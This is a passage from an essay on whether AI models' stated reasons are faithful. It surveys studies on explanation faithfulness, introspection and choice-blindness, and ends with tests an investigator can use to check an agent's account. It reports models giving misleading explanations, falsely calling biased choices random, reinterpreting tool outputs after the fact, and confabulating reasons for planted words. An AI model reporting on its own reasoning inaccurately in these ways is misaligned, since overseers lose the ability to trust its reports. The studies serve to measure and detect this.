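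It would be a mistake to conclude that stated reasons tell us nothing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models questions about matters such as heart disease and income, along with slightly altered versions of the same questions. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer to the altered question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. If their accuracy was *a* without the explanation and *b* with it, the score was

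> (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which broke that principle and suggests that the sex of the victims made a difference.

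Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons more directly. Small open models answered a question by choosing among several short profiles, then said which option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model said it had rejected a 1921 film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

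Overall, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one group of three models, with an odds ratio of 3.57, but a second group of three did not confirm this. The clearest effect came from the irrelevant sentences, which had nothing to do with the stated reason. They changed the choice more often when Rastogi put them in the profile the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

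Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can describe changes to a text that would actually change their verdict on it, and links each doubling in size to a gain of 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend within the Qwen family but no clear trend among commercial models. Random variation complicates all such comparisons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different outputs and different explanations for the same input, so a single run can't establish whether an explanation is faithful.

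An artificial agent's claim that it chose for no reason can be just as misleading as a made-up reason. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, to choose between pairs of them for a group of friends who had asked for a completely random choice. Without any tools, GPT-5.5 tended to choose the activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it. Most of the models showed some bias, although Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed none at their highest reasoning setting. The models usually presented their choices as random.

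Giving GPT-5.5 access to a clock, which it could have used to generate a random choice, reduced the correlation only to 0.53. It often decided what the time would mean only after reading it. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing for some friends between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73 out of 100, and going to a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one run it let an even number stand for the mountain, and in another, where that rule would have sent the friends to the nightclub, it used a different rule. A coin-flipping tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, reduced GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14.

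Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have chosen what they thought best for the friends, since the two kinds of rating were closely related. Either way, something favoured one option, so a report that the choice was random was false. The sales agent's even odds are stipulated, but someone would have to measure the odds for a real agent.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Whether a model has anything like practical knowledge depends on what it can report apart from its own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which researchers showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, models typically replied that it was an accident.

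A model could give this reply by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether it also used its earlier internal state, the researchers added a pattern of activity representing "bread" while the model processed the text before the word. The model then tended to accept the word as its own and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern only while the model read the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. So the answer depended partly on what the model had been representing before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly among the models tested.

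An agent who replies "it was an accident" refuses the question about a reason, as does one who gives Anscombe's reply, "I was not aware I was doing that." *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and doesn't depend on that state only through the model's earlier output. The report must also draw on an internal representation of that state *as* the model's own, a condition the experiments didn't test directly. The condition about earlier output is close to the requirement that practical knowledge should not rest on observing oneself.

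But the experiment also shows that a model can wrongly claim an intention, since the researchers chose the word "bread" and planted its representation, and the model still said that it had meant to say it. The model's access to its own states is also unreliable. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time, even under the best conditions. And the experiments reveal a capacity to look back at an earlier state, whereas practical knowledge is of what one is doing now.

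Even a model with reliable access to its earlier states might have to read the file name to know which one it had drawn. Before the draw, "sales-report" and "report-sales" were equally likely, so its earlier state would fit either. If someone secretly replaced one name with the other, the model might well accept the new one as intended. We could hardly blame it, because the shopper wouldn't notice either if someone swapped the tins in her basket.

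Wu's tests on fifteen models suggest that models are more likely to accept a false report of their choice when their original preference was weak. Each model compared two answers and explained its preference, and was then told calmly that it had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false report in 4% to 33% of cases.

Some of the models that objected seem to have been relying on their own written explanation. When Wu had them state a choice without explaining it, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false reports, up from 1.5%, though six models still detected nearly all of them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer that it saw as its own, but not to the same kind of answer when the experimenters attributed it to another model.

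### Using the answer

An investigator who wants to know why the sales agent used "sales-report" should ask it, because stated reasons carry some information and asking costs almost nothing. The answer is a hypothesis that she can then test:

1. She can return the model to its state just before the choice and repeat the choice many times. If the names come up equally often, the agent had no reason to prefer the one it used.
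2. She can substitute the other name and ask the agent why it chose that. If it defends "report-sales" just as fluently, its first answer was poor evidence about the choice.
3. She can alter the consideration that the agent cited, for example by saying that the user always searches by type of document. If the odds then move towards "report-sales", ease of searching does influence the choice, even though it didn't decide between the names in the original case.
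4. She can tell the agent that the folder already contains a file called "sales-report". If it changes the name, it can adjust what it is doing in response to a reason against it.

None of this requires her to trust the agent's account of itself. Some of it requires access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary user may not have, but the user can still ask the same question in several new conversations and see whether the name and the reason change together.

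The agent's answer doesn't show whether it saved the file intentionally. A program could print "because it is easier to find" after everything it did, including a crash, and the drummer says "no reason" about something she is doing on purpose. The fourth test would provide better evidence, because it bears on the control that distinguishes drumming from a twitch, but it wouldn't show that a desire caused the saving or that the agent has practical knowledge.
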